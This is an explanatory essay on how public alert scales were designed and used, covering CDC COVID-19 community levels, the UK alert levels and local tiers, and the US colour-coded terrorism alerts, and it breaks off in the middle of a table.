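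The higher cut points probably caused more delay than the new indicator did. Suppose an outbreak doubles every week and a county reaches 50 cases per 100,000 on 1 November. Under the old scale, the mask advice would start that day. The county would reach 200 cases on 15 November and, if it also had at least 10 admissions by then, would move to high on the new scale. The higher cut points would delay the warning by two weeks, while the choice of indicator would delay it by about a day. A two-week delay matters more if the aim is to prevent infections than if it is only to keep hospitals working.

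### Two maps at once

CDC told hospitals and nursing homes to keep using the transmission levels. This makes sense because a visitor or nurse could bring the virus in to frail patients. That risk depends on how many people nearby are infected, which the number of occupied hospital beds poorly reflects.

Each county therefore had a level on two different scales. In late February 2022, more than 97% of counties had substantial or high transmission and 23% had a low community level, so at least a fifth of counties had both. A care assistant in one of these counties would have needed a mask at the nursing home but not in the supermarket. The advice was consistent, because the patients were more vulnerable than the shoppers, but a worker who looked up the county's level had to know which of the two similarly named scales to use.

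National Nurses United predicted that the new scale would confuse the public. The prediction was plausible because "low" meant few infections on one map and little strain on hospitals on the other. CDC could have reduced the risk by naming the scales after what they measured, such as "infection level" and "hospital level".

### How well the levels predicted deaths

CDC had chosen its cut points to predict severe illness but had not published the death rate to expect at each level, so Joshua Salomon and Alyssa Bilinski compared the levels with deaths three weeks later. *Evaluation of the United States definitions for COVID-19 community risk levels* (Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues, 2022) cites their result that about 70% of county warnings of elevated mortality were correct during the Delta and Omicron waves (the positive predictive value). Salomon and Bilinski also found that a rule with a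 cut point for beds of 5% instead of 10% predicted deaths about as well.

A predictive value is hard to interpret without knowing how common high mortality is. Suppose a rule detects 80% of the counties where mortality will be high (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of the others (its specificity). If mortality will be high in 74% of counties, about 92% of the rule's warnings are correct. If it will be high in 25%, only 57% are correct, although the rule's sensitivity and specificity are the same. *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic* (Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield, 2023) found that the population-weighted share of counties with high mortality varied about that much between quarters.

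They defined high mortality as more than one death per 100,000 people a week, with reference to the peak of influenza and another common respiratory virus in a severe season. They also made the cost of errors explicit. An official should act when the probability of high mortality is above

1 ÷ (1 + w)

where w is the net benefit of acting when mortality would be high, divided by the cost of acting unnecessarily. If the two are equal, w is 1 and the official should act above 50%. If a missed surge is twice as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 33%, and if it is half as costly, 67%. CDC's levels left this choice implicit.

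Bilinski and colleagues then tested simpler rules based on cases alone, admissions alone or combinations of indicators. They chose the fixed cut points that worked best for April to December 2021 and applied them to January to September 2022. For states, the rules' accuracy fell from 83–87% in the first period to 45–68% in the second. CDC's levels did worse than these rules in the first period but as well or better in the second. The best fixed rule in the second period predicted high mortality in three weeks if mortality was already high.

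Fixed cut points became outdated because the virus was killing a smaller share of hospital patients. Based on the ratios in Scobie and colleagues, 10 weekly admissions per 100,000 people corresponded to about 1.7 deaths until March 2022 and about 0.7 over the following year. An admission rate that had indicated high mortality therefore came to indicate mortality below the threshold.

Bilinski and colleagues proposed recalculating the rule every week from recent admissions and deaths. In 2022 these updated rules were right for 77–83% of states. With false alarms and misses weighted equally, they beat CDC's levels by 12 percentage points in states but only 6 in counties, the level at which people looked up their risk. The rules needed only admissions and deaths, so health departments would not have needed to report data on cases or hospital beds for this purpose.

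An adaptive rule is harder to explain, because 12 admissions might count as high in March but not in June. It is also updated using deaths, which lag infections. Bilinski and colleagues acknowledge that if a much deadlier variant appeared abroad, officials would have to act before there was any data on it to update the rule.

A scale meant to protect hospitals can be tested against hospital capacity as well as deaths. *Generating simple classification rules to predict local surges in COVID-19 hospitalizations* criticises CDC's levels for having no explicit link to whether patients would exceed local hospital capacity, and proposes rules that predict this four or eight weeks ahead. Austin, Texas, had already built such a link into its alert system, which relied on admissions. Researchers chose triggers that, in their model, gave a 95% chance that hospitals would not be overrun, according to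 UT Austin's *System Linked to Operational Hospitals, Shorter Lockdowns, Lives Saved*. An official there could explain the purpose of a trigger more easily than an official using CDC's cut point of 10 admissions.

### Levels that changed too often

A level can predict well and still be awkward to use if it keeps changing. Mokhtar and colleagues applied the community levels to two years of data, from July 2020 to July 2022. About a quarter of counties changed level from one week to the next, and 40% changed at least once in three weeks. They also calculated how often a county stayed at the same level for three consecutive weeks:

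| Level in the first week | All counties, with missing bed data estimated | Without the missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.9% | 83.7% |
| Medium | 30.0% | 35.3% |
| High | 57.2% | 81.7% |

The two columns differ because the government withheld about 40% of the hospital bed figures, where numbers were very small. The method of filling those gaps may account for much of the apparent instability at the low and high levels. The medium level was unstable in both columns because it covered a narrow range, and counties often passed through it on the way up or down.

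Rural counties changed level most often. In an area of 50,000 people, four admissions a week is a rate of 8 per 100,000 and five is a rate of 10, so one more patient can move the level from low to medium. CDC reduced this problem by calculating hospital figures for groups of counties that share hospitals, but some of those groups are small too.

Mokhtar and colleagues tried widening the medium level. Lowering the bed cut point from 10% to 5% raised the share of medium counties that stayed medium for three weeks from 30% to 45%. Lowering the first cut point for admissions from 10 to 5 as well raised it to 53%. They expected both versions to predict deaths about as well as the original, but nobody had tested the second one. Both would have put more counties at medium, but the added burden would have been small because most of the advice at that level was for people at high risk.

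Another remedy is hysteresis, which means using a lower cut point for moving down a level than for moving up, as in the riverside town's flood scale. CDC's scale used the same cut points in both directions. In the invented example below, a county stays under 200 cases per 100,000. With hysteresis, it enters the medium level at 10 admissions and leaves only when admissions fall below 7.

| Week | Admissions per 100,000 | One cut point at 10 | Up at 10, down below 7 |
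|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Low | Low |
| 2 | 11 | Medium | Medium |
| 3 | 9 | Low | Medium |
| 4 | 11 | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | 8 | Low | Medium |
| 6 | 6 | Low | Low |

With a single cut point, the county's level changes four times. Hysteresis reduces that to two, but it also keeps the county at medium in weeks 3 and 5, when its admissions would otherwise make it low.

*Sequential Bayesian Inference in Hidden Markov Stochastic Kinetic Models* (2013) explains why a gap between the two cut points can be useful. In its model, a health agency bears the costs of illness, of the response while it lasts and, possibly, of each change of policy. To minimise the total, the agency changes policy only when the evidence is strong enough, and between the cut points it continues what it was already doing. The gap should therefore be wide for a measure that is expensive to start and stop, such as closing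 schools, and narrow for masks, which people can easily put on or take off.

Some local officials used a waiting period instead. According to Tarrant County Public Health's *COVID 19 Level of Transmission Indicators*, the Texas county changed its transmission level only after the figures had stayed in the new range for two consecutive days. This filtered out little besides one-day reporting errors, because each figure was a seven-day total and figures from consecutive days shared six days of data.

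Frequent changes can also damage trust in a scale that is working correctly. Italy's national health institute rated each region's risk every week from May 2020. According to *COVID-19 response*, small clusters in the first summer raised some regions from low to moderate risk, and the ratings fell again once officials had contained the clusters. Experts misread these changes as false alarms and began to distrust the method. The indicators were written into law, so the institute could not easily change them and had to explain them better.

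### From community levels to hospital admissions

CDC dropped the community levels in May 2023. The US public health emergency ended on 11 May, along with the national collection of case counts, on which the levels depended. The replacement used only weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 people, with fewer than 10 rated low, 10 to 19.9 medium and 20 or more high.

The new level could be lower than the old one but never higher. For example, a county with 250 cases and 15 admissions went from high to medium. But Scobie and colleagues compared the two methods across 3,220 counties from February 2022 to March 2023 and reported that the levels agreed more than 99% of the time.

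That agreement, more than 99%, is surprisingly high. The same paper gives an average of 15.5 cases per admission from April 2022, so a county with 15 admissions would typically have had about 230 cases. It would have been rated high under the old method and medium under the new one. For the methods to agree so often, counties with roughly 13 to 20 admissions must have been very rare or must have reported unusually few cases. The comparison is therefore weaker support for dropping case counts than the 99% figure suggests.

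CDC planned to publish the admission level alongside separate indicators. The share of deaths due to COVID-19 would show severity, while emergency visits and test positivity would give earlier warning. Test positivity had been one of the two measures in the transmission scale, but CDC left it out of the community levels in 2022. The positivity data now came from a voluntary network of more than 450 laboratories. CDC reported them only for regions of several states because some states had too few participating laboratories, though county health officers could still see local admissions.

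## The UK's COVID-19 alert levels and local tiers

In May 2020 the UK government announced five national COVID-19 alert levels, which were meant to determine how strict social distancing rules would be. In practice, ministers tightened and relaxed the rules on other grounds. By the autumn, England had a second scale, the local tiers, with rules attached to each tier.

### Five levels and an equation

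The next table summarises the first definitions of the levels, from the UK Government's *Our plan to rebuild* (2020), and the last, from the UK Health Security Agency's *UK COVID-19 alert level methodology*.

| Level | May 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | COVID-19 not known to be present in the UK | Present, but cases and transmission are low |
| 2 | Present, but cases and transmission are low | In general circulation, but direct pressure on health care is low and transmission is stable or falling |
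| 3 | An epidemic in general circulation | In general circulation |
| 4 | As level 3, with transmission high or rising exponentially | As level 3, with high transmission and pressure on health care that is widespread and either substantial or rising |
| 5 | As level 4, with a material risk of overwhelmed health services | As level 4, with a material risk that COVID-19 directly overwhelms health services |

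Boris Johnson, then prime minister, introduced the levels in a televised address on 10 May. He said that the level would depend mainly on R, the reproductive number, and the number of cases, according to LBC's *Boris Johnson coronavirus speech full text*. A graphic then turned this into an equation, in front of about 27 million viewers by the count of Ahuja, in *Boris Johnson’s Covid-19 threat alert system is a parody of mathematical precision*:

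COVID alert level = R (rate of infection) + number of infections

This sum can't produce a number between 1 and 5. The government estimated that 136,000 people in England were infected on 9 May and that R across the UK was between 0.5 and 0.9. Adding these gives an alert level of at least 136,000.5. People on Twitter joked about this using other figures, and The Spectator Australia's *How Number 10 should illustrate its Covid alert formula* (2020) quotes a version that comes to 183,000.7.

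The sum also makes R almost irrelevant. If R rose from 0.9 to 1.1, the epidemic would go from shrinking to growing, but the total would rise by only 0.2. The Conversation's *Coronavirus why the maths behind COVID alert levels makes no sense* explains that the underlying mistake is adding quantities in different units, because infections are a number of people and R is a ratio with no unit. If officials had counted infections in thousands, the same epidemic would have scored 136.9 instead of 136,000.9.

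Multiplying the two would at least give a meaningful number, since 136,000 people who each infect 0.9 others on average cause about 122,000 new infections. But the product doesn't show whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking. An outbreak of 60,000 infections with an R of 0.5 and one of 10,000 with an R of 3 would both cause 30,000 new infections, although the first is halving and the second is tripling. A usable rule would have to treat size and growth separately, perhaps in a lookup table. Prospect's *What exactly is the R number and how useful is it?* (2020) mocked the equation but accepted that its two quantities were the most relevant to the spread of the disease. There is no sign that officials ever calculated a level from the equation.

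### Who set the level

The government's plan was inconsistent about who would set the alert level. It made the new Joint Biosecurity Centre "responsible for setting" the level, but it also had the Centre advise the chief medical officers, who would then advise ministers. In practice, the Centre, and later the UK Health Security Agency, advised the chief medical officers of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, who agreed on a level and recommended it to ministers.

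In late May 2020 the Centre asked for comments on its draft criteria from SPI-M-O, the group of epidemic modellers who advised the government. SPI-M-O (2020) broadly supported the approach but found several weaknesses. Level 2 covered anything from 50 to 1,800 confirmed infections a day, a range that might need very different responses, so the modellers suggested calling it "rising 2" or "falling 2". They disagreed about whether to rely on one simple indicator. Some wanted a threshold that everyone could check, while others feared that a "knife edge" would put pressure on decision-makers and lead to perverse results.

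The modellers also pointed out that a threshold based on confirmed infections depends on testing. If laboratories adopted a more sensitive test, the count could cross the threshold without any change in transmission, so officials might hesitate to adopt the better test. A threshold based on how fast infections were doubling would avoid this. The modellers also noted that the draft didn't cover what to do at each level. New Zealand, by contrast, had defined its levels by what people were allowed to do.

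The criteria for the alert levels were first published on 5 January 2021, according to the UK Health Security Agency. By then the level had already changed three times. In the final version, a move from level 3 to level 4 depended on eight questions, including whether R was above 1, whether confirmed infections were doubling in less than seven days, whether there were more than 30,000 new infections a day, and whether hospital admissions had risen by at least 25% in a week. Level 5 depended only on whether demand for health care would exceed capacity within 21 days, either across the UK or in part of it.

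Officials combined these thresholds with expert judgement, so none triggered a change automatically. They could raise the level quickly, even for a new variant alone, but wanted at least four weeks of decline in the important measures before lowering it. They then waited at least four more weeks before recommending another reduction. The level changed only eight times in almost three years, far less often than the CDC's county levels.

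### The same level with different rules

Johnson had promised that "the lower the level the fewer the measures". The next table shows each change of level alongside the rules in England at the time.

| Date | Alert level | Rules in England |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2020 | 4 at launch | First lockdown, slightly relaxed from 13 May |
| 19 June 2020 | 4 to 3 | Shops had reopened four days earlier; pubs still closed |
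| 21 September 2020 | 3 to 4 | Pubs open; groups limited to six people |
| 4 January 2021 | 4 to 5 | Johnson announced the third lockdown the same day |
| 25 February 2021 | 5 to 4 | Third lockdown continued |
| 10 May 2021 | 4 to 3 | Shops and outdoor hospitality already open |
| 12 December 2021 | 3 to 4 | Masks in many indoor places; working from home from the next day |
| 20 May 2022 | 4 to 3 | No legal restrictions |
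| 31 August 2022 | 3 to 2 | No legal restrictions |
| 29 March 2023 | Suspended | No legal restrictions |

The alert level and the restrictions diverged most clearly at Level 4. It stayed in force from 21 September 2020 to 4 January 2021, while England went from open pubs to three local tiers, a national lockdown, tougher tiers and then a fourth tier. Level 4 returned in December 2021 because of the Omicron variant and lasted until the following May, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Britain reduce Covid alert level as Omicron subsides* (2022). England ended its last legal restrictions in February 2022, so it spent about 12 weeks at the second-highest alert level with no legal restrictions.

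The level also lagged behind decisions it was supposed to guide. The government began to ease the first lockdown while the level was 4, and shops reopened before it fell to 3. A new level and a major change in the rules came together only in January 2021.

Ministers used other criteria for their decisions. They set five tests for easing the first lockdown, including a sustained fall in deaths. The UK Government's *COVID-19 Response Summer 2021* (2021) used four tests for the last step of reopening, and the government's plan for the following winter made stricter measures depend on pressure on the National Health Service (NHS). During the first easing, the Tony Blair Institute's *Reset how UK's Covid-19 strategy must change rebuild confidence* counted three phases, three steps, five tests and five alert levels. It complained that these overlapped and had no explicit link to lifting particular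 restrictions, so people might suspect that the pace of easing depended on something other than risk.

Immunity had made infections less dangerous by 2022, so a rule that tied level 4 to lockdown would have closed shops that March for little benefit. That is a reasonable argument for revising the rules attached to each level, but not for having none. Without any rules, a shop manager who heard that the level had risen to 4 could not tell whether to close, buy masks for the staff or carry on as usual.

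The meaning of the numbers also changed. The original level 1 was almost unreachable because the virus was very unlikely to disappear, as the government had acknowledged from the start. The August 2022 revision gave level 1 roughly the old meaning of level 2, and widened level 2 to include a virus in general circulation. At the end of that month the chief medical officers moved the UK to level 2. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Covid Alert Level Reduced to Two* (2022), they cited a fall in severe illness, deaths and infections, but did not say that infections were low, which was a condition of the original level 2. Part of the reduction may therefore have come from the new wording, much as some US counties moved to a lower risk level overnight when CDC changed its measurements.

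### England's three tiers

A single level for the whole UK could not show where the epidemic was worst. *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths* (Davies, Barnard and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that found about one person in 45 infected in north-west England in late October 2020, compared with one in 200 in the south-east. The government had already introduced three tiers for local areas in England on 14 October. These were officially called "local COVID alert levels" and were labelled medium, high and very high. England therefore had two alert scales with nearly the same name, and the local one had no "low" level.

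| Tier | Main rules from 14 October 2020 | Main rules from 2 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Groups of up to six; pubs close at 10 pm | Much the same |
| 2 | No mixing of households indoors | Pubs can open only if they serve substantial meals |
| 3 | Pubs close unless they serve meals; no mixing in private gardens | Pubs and restaurants sell takeaway food only |
| 4 (from 20 December) | Did not exist | Stay at home; non-essential shops close |

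A second national lockdown interrupted the tiers from 5 November to 2 December.

The government chose each area's tier by judgement. Its winter plan of November 2020 listed five indicators: the case rate in all age groups, the rate among people over 60, how fast cases were rising or falling, the share of tests that were positive, and pressure on the NHS. The plan set no rigid thresholds, because the same figures could mean different things in different places. A hundred cases in a student hall, for example, are less dangerous than a hundred in care homes. But without thresholds, a council could not work out what it would take to leave a tier, or show that ministers had treated it differently from its neighbours.

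In October, local leaders also bargained with the government over their areas' tiers. Tier 3 closed businesses, so local leaders wanted money for the owners and workers affected, and the government preferred to have their agreement. It reached deals with Liverpool and Lancashire. In Greater Manchester, the mayor, Andy Burnham, wanted £65 million and the government offered £60 million. The talks collapsed on 20 October, and Johnson imposed Tier 3 from 23 October, nine days after the system began. In an outbreak that doubles every two weeks, infections grow by 56% in nine days.

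Burnham had a reason to hold out, since workers who lose a third of their wages may be unable to obey the rules. But once the level was open to negotiation, it no longer reflected only the danger. Davies and colleagues' model closely tracked hospital admissions and deaths that autumn, but it failed to predict the tiers that two of England's seven regions would be in by the end of October. They took this as a sign that political decisions are hard to predict.

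Rules varied even within a tier. Laydon, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, found that gyms had to close in six of the local authorities in Tier 3 but not in the others. In December 2020 the government made the rules uniform and stopped negotiating extra measures area by area.

### What the tiers did to transmission

Researchers have estimated the effect of the tiers in several ways. The percentages in brackets are 95% intervals.

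| Study | Comparison | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | Movement and social contacts before and after the October tiers, converted into R | R 2% lower (0–4%) | R 10% lower (6–14%) |
| Laydon and colleagues | R in 310 local authorities, July to November 2020 | R 6% lower (5–7%) | R 23% lower (21–25%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hospital admissions in December's Tier 3 areas and similar Tier 2 areas | Used as the comparison | Admissions 17% lower (13–21%) |

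Davies and colleagues did not measure the tiers' effect on infections directly, because admissions and deaths respond too slowly. They took location data from smartphones, used a survey of daily contacts to estimate how many people each person met, and calculated the change in R that would result. Then they put these changes into a model of the epidemic to project the six months from 1 October 2020:

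| Scenario for England | Hospital admissions | Deaths | Peak intensive care use, compared with the first wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiers and no lockdown | 280,000 | 58,500 | 168% |
| Tiers only | 238,000 | 48,600 | 131% |
| Tiers and a four-week lockdown as strict as that in Wales, with schools open | 186,000 | 36,800 | 90% |

On these figures, the tiers would have saved about 10,000 lives but still left intensive care units with more patients than in the spring. The lockdown row was too optimistic. The modellers assumed that the lockdown would cut R by 32%, as similar rules had in Wales, but people in England changed their behaviour less and R fell by about 22%. The projections also did not include the Alpha variant, which spread in the following weeks.

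Laydon and colleagues used cases, deaths and blood tests to estimate R each week in each local authority, then compared areas under different rules. The tiers had lasted only three weeks, so the researchers also assigned tiers to earlier weeks, based on the restrictions each area had at the time. Tier 1 made no detectable difference, largely because its main rule, the limit of six people, had already applied across England for a month. Average R fell from 1.3 to 1.1 in the two weeks after the tiers began, but the national trend had been improving since late September, so the tiers account for only part of the fall.

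The two estimates for Tier 3, 10% and 23%, probably differ because they measure different things. Davies and colleagues measured only the change from the day before the tiers began, when many northern towns already had local restrictions. Laydon and colleagues measured the effect of all restrictions, including those already in place. Their intervals are also too narrow, because they treated each estimate of R as exact, and their model did not allow for the possibility that a tier might increase transmission.

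The difference matters because, in an area with an R of 1.25, a 23% cut brings R down to 0.96 and the epidemic shrinks, while a 10% cut leaves it at 1.13 and the epidemic keeps growing. Laydon and colleagues calculated that if every local authority had been in Tier 3 in early November, 93% would have had an R below 1; only 29% actually did. If they are right, the October tiers failed mainly because the government put too few areas in Tier 3, but if Davies and colleagues are closer to the truth, Tier 3 itself was too weak.

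Zhang, Hungerford and colleagues (2025) examined the tougher December tiers in *Impact of tiered restrictions in December 2020 on COVID-19 hospitalisations in England*. They compared Tier 3 neighbourhoods with a synthetic control, a group of Tier 2 neighbourhoods weighted to match them on age, deprivation, past COVID-19 hospital admissions and several other characteristics. The two groups had identical admission rates for the 12 weeks before Tier 3 took effect. Admissions then rose in both, but more slowly in the Tier 3 areas, which had about 8,200 fewer admissions than expected over nine weeks.

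The 17% figure cannot be compared with the cuts in R, because small differences in R accumulate. If R is 5% lower in one area than in another, infections there will be 19% lower after four rounds of transmission. The 17% estimate may also be somewhat low. Zhang and colleagues classified each neighbourhood by its first December tier throughout, but London, which began in Tier 2, moved to Tier 3 on 16 December and to Tier 4 four days later. Their Tier 2 comparison group therefore included areas that were under stricter rules for part of the period.

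The studies agree that Tier 3 slowed the epidemic and that the lower tiers did little. But Tier 3 did not stop the winter wave, since hospital admissions rose until mid-January even under the tougher version.

### Why England needed a fourth tier

The government created Tier 4 on 20 December, 18 days after it had toughened the other three. The immediate reason was the Alpha variant, which had emerged in Kent during the autumn and spread more easily than the older virus. If Tier 3 rules held R at 0.9 for the older virus, R would be 1.35 for a variant that was 50% more transmissible. Contacts would then have to fall by another 26% to bring R down to 1, and Tier 3 had no further measures that could achieve this.

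Tier 3 had no upper limit, like Category 5 for hurricanes. This did more harm in the tier system because every area in Tier 3 had the same rules, however bad its outbreak became. The new Tier 4 added an instruction to stay at home, whereas a hypothetical Category 6 would not change what people are told to do.

The five indicators also did not measure which variant was spreading. In the figures that Zhang and colleagues used to match neighbourhoods, 43% of positive tests in the Tier 2 areas showed a marker of Alpha, compared with 23% in the Tier 3 areas, so the areas with more of the faster-spreading variant had weaker rules. There was some reason for the difference in rules, because Tier 3 areas had twice the rate of hospital admissions in the preceding weeks, but admissions are a lagging indicator. The rise in cases could have been a warning, but only after the variant had become common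 enough to affect the total.

By the end of December most people in England were in Tier 4. On 6 January 2021 a national lockdown replaced the tiers, and England did not use them again.

### Scotland's five levels

Scotland introduced its own local scale on 2 November 2020, with levels from 0 to 4. Level 0 was close to normal life, and Level 4 closed non-essential shops as well as pubs. Scotland therefore had near-lockdown rules ready seven weeks before England added Tier 4. The Scottish Government published ranges for its indicators, including forecasts of cases and hospital use, but ministers made the final decision.

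On 20 November Scotland moved 11 council areas, including Glasgow, to Level 4, the highest level on its scale. It set 11 December as the end date, so businesses that had to close knew how long the closure was meant to last. The numbering was less helpful, because the UK as a whole was also at level 4, but on a separate scale that went up to 5.

Scotland's top level also proved too weak for the Alpha variant. Mainland Scotland went to Level 4 on 26 December, and on 5 January the government added a legal duty to stay at home. The extra level had given ministers more scope to tighten restrictions than ministers in England had in early December.

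### The Inquiry's verdict

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by former judge Heather Hallett, reported on these decisions in November 2025. It found that all four UK governments had done "too little, too late". In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett wrote that England's tier system was among the measures that were "unlikely to be effective". She concluded that a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown in late September or early October 2020, could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it.

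The Inquiry credited Scotland's swift and strict local measures with slowing the rise in cases and avoiding a nationwide lockdown that autumn. It linked Wales's age-standardised death rate between August and December, the highest of the four nations, partly to failed local restrictions. This suggests that speed and strictness matter more than whether the rules are local or national.

Scotland's better result must come partly from decisions made before its five levels existed, so it is weaker evidence for them than it first appears. The government had eased restrictions more gradually in the summer, and in early October, more than three weeks before the levels began, it had closed pubs across the central belt, where most Scots live.

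The finding on England's tiers is sound if the aim was to stop the epidemic growing, because Tiers 1 and 2 had little effect and most of the country was in one of them during October. But the tiers did have some effect, since Zhang and colleagues found thousands fewer hospital admissions under the tougher December version.

The circuit breaker is more open to dispute. In Davies and colleagues' model, the best time for a single four-week lockdown was early to mid-November, close to the date the government chose. An earlier lockdown would have saved more lives up to the end of January but left more people susceptible, and total deaths by the end of March would have been higher.

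That result depends on the government doing nothing more when cases rose again, which Davies and colleagues thought unlikely. They also noted that vaccines made early action more valuable, because a person who avoided infection in October might be vaccinated before the next wave. Vaccination began in December, so the evidence on balance supports the Inquiry's view on timing, but it is less certain how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved.

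In its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also criticised how governments explained the rules. It found that complicated regulations, local restrictions and differences between the four nations made it hard for people to know which rules applied to them. Confusion between advice and law undermined trust and sometimes made enforcement practically impossible. Someone who lived in one tier, worked in another and visited a parent in Wales had to follow three sets of rules, and the UK alert level would not have helped them work out what any of those rules were.

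## The US colour-coded terrorism alerts and levels that stay up

The Homeland Security Advisory System, the colour-coded US terrorism scale used from 2002 to 2011, had no equivalent of the weeks of decline that UK officials wanted to see before lowering their COVID-19 alert level. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and commercial aviation stayed at orange for more than four years.

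### Five colours and few instructions

In the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials across the country issued their own terrorism warnings. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) describes an FBI warning that kept 18,000 police agencies on high alert for over two months. The colour-coded alerts were an attempt to give the public a baseline. Gordon Johndroe, a former official in the White House's Office of Homeland Security, told Grossman that the public had lacked one and couldn't tell whether the threat was greater than the week before.

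| Colour and name | Stated risk of attack | Examples of measures for federal agencies to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Green, Low | Low | Train staff; check buildings for weaknesses |
| Blue, Guarded | General | Test communications with command posts; update emergency procedures |
| Yellow, Elevated | Significant | Watch critical places more closely; coordinate plans with neighbouring authorities |
| Orange, High | High | Take extra precautions at public events; limit access to threatened buildings |
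| Red, Severe | Severe | Restrict transport; close government buildings |

The risk descriptions barely distinguished the levels, since two officials could easily disagree about whether a risk was "significant" or "high". Each level added measures to those of the levels below, but the White House left each federal agency to write its own list. Only red came with guidance on how long it should last. Its measures were not meant to continue for substantial periods under most circumstances.

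After the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was created, its Secretary took over setting the alert level from the Attorney General. *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that DHS had not documented how it assessed intelligence, decided on a level or notified other agencies. Many of the federal agencies and states that answered GAO's questionnaire had first learned of a change in level from the news media. They generally received no specific information about the threat, so they struggled to judge whether they were at risk.

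The directive that created the scale suggested measures for agencies at every alert level but none for citizens, so local governments offered general advice. The Town of Hooksett's *Homeland Security Advisory System* told residents to continue normal activities, report suspicious ones, and store food and water. This advice is reasonable at any time, so a change of colour gave households little reason to act differently.

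### Every change of colour

The next table lists every national and sector alert in the Department of Homeland Security's published chronology. All were orange except the one marked red.

| Dates | Who was covered | Length | Reason for raising the level | Reason for lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–24 September 2002 | Whole country | 14 days | An al-Qaeda operative described plots timed for the 9/11 anniversary | The anniversary had passed; some plots had been disrupted |
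| 7–27 February 2003 | Whole country | 20 days | Reports of plans to attack flats and hotels | The period around the Hajj had passed |
| 17 March–16 April 2003 | Whole country | 30 days | Expected attacks in response to a war in Iraq | A review of intelligence |
| 20–30 May 2003 | Whole country | 10 days | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco | Fewer signs of a threat; the Memorial Day holiday had passed |
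| 21 December 2003–9 January 2004 | Whole country | 19 days | A large increase in threat reports | The holidays had passed |
| 1 August–10 November 2004 | Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | 101 days | Unusually specific information about targets | Permanent security measures were in place |
| 7 July–12 August 2005 | Mass transit | 36 days | The London bombings | Long-term security measures were in place |
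| 10–13 August 2006 | Flights from the UK to the US (red) | 3 days | To match Britain's own alert level | Lowered to orange, like other flights |
| 10 August 2006–April 2011 | Other commercial flights, joined by those from the UK on 13 August | About 4 years 8 months | A precaution against remaining plotters and copycats | Never lowered; the scale was abolished |

The whole country was at orange five times, for a total of 93 days, or under 3% of the nine years. It was at yellow the rest of the time. The government never used green or blue, and it applied red only to flights from the UK. The national alert therefore used only two of the five levels, and it did not change after January 2004.

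Each national orange alert ended within about a month, so the popular picture of a country stuck at orange is wrong. The national level stayed at yellow and the aviation level at orange. FEDweek observed in 2009 that the scale "essentially defaults to yellow". According to the encyclopedia entry *Homeland Security Advisory System*, a court had already refused to accept an "elevated" (yellow) level as grounds for searching protesters, noting that the level had been yellow for most of the scale's existence.

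Aviation is a harder case because the threat to aircraft continued. The level had been orange for more than three years when a passenger tried to detonate a bomb on a flight to Detroit in December 2009, and it did not change after the attempt. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still listed airlines at orange in November 2010. A traveller could not tell from the colour whether officials knew of a new plot or were still responding to the one from 2006.

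### What an orange alert cost

Cities paid for much of the response to an orange alert. In March 2003, shortly after the third national alert began, the US Conference of Mayors surveyed 145 cities, which together were spending an extra $21.4 million a week on security. Government Technology's *Cities Projected to Spend Nearly $70 Million Per Week on Homeland Security* gives the survey's estimate for all cities as nearly $70 million a week. At that rate, the 30-day alert would have cost about $300 million.

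That total is only a rough guide. The survey attributed the spending to both the Iraq war and the alert, and cities would probably have posted some extra guards during the war whatever the alert level. Accounts also disagree about when the extra spending began, with the Southeast Missourian dating it from the move to orange on 17 March and Nextgov's *High alert status costs cities* (2003) dating it from September 2001. Martin O'Malley, then mayor of Baltimore, called the figures "very subjective" but said that mayors were ready to defend them.

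The city figures in American City & County's *In One Door, Out The Other* also vary too much for the cities to have counted costs the same way. New York's $5 million a week was about 62 cents per resident, while Atlanta's $2.25 million was $5.40 per resident. The ten cities listed account for three-quarters of the survey's total, so a national estimate depends heavily on how typical a few high-spending cities were.

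Federal agencies had less to pay. Most of those that answered GAO said they already operated at high security whatever the alert colour, and their extra costs were generally below 1% of their homeland security funding. Some state and local costs also fell over time. During a later orange alert, California's Highway Patrol cut its additional spending by 20% from the previous one, and New Hampshire, Colorado and many smaller cities reported no extra cost, according to the Southeast Missourian. They may have become more efficient or stopped doing much in response. Charles Pena of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted in Taipei Times (2003) that local governments would eventually say they could not afford to respond.

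### Why a raised level stays up

The official who set the colour did not pay these bills, but would have taken the blame if an attack had happened after lowering it. A simple model, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates how this can keep an alert level high.

Suppose an orange alert costs cities and companies $50 million a month. The official feels this only through complaints from mayors, which are as unpleasant as losing $5,000 a month. If an attack follows a decision to lower the level, the official's career is over, a loss worth $10 million. The official therefore lowers the level when

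monthly burden of complaints > chance of an attack that month × blame for having lowered the level

If the chance of an attack is 0.2% a month, the right-hand side is $20,000 and the level stays up. It comes down only when the chance falls below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

The public would lower the alert level much sooner than the official would. Suppose that the alert prevents one attack in ten and that an attack does $5 billion of damage. At a monthly chance of 0.2%, the alert prevents $1 million of expected damage and costs $50 million. The alert is worth its cost only when the monthly chance is above 10%. The official's threshold is much lower partly because people will blame the official for any attack after the level comes down, even though the alert would have prevented only one in ten.

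Suppose a sunset rule makes the alert lapse every month unless the official renews it. If an attack follows a lapse, the official is blamed less than for a decision to lower the level, because everyone knew the end date in advance. Put that blame at $1 million. Renewal takes effort, since the official must show that the threat persists. If that effort is worth $3,000, renewing costs $8,000 a month, including the complaints. The official then renews only when the chance of an attack is above 0.8%.

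In the next table, the chance starts at 16% and halves every month.

| Months since the alert began | Chance of an attack that month | Best for the public | Official without a sunset | Official with a monthly sunset |
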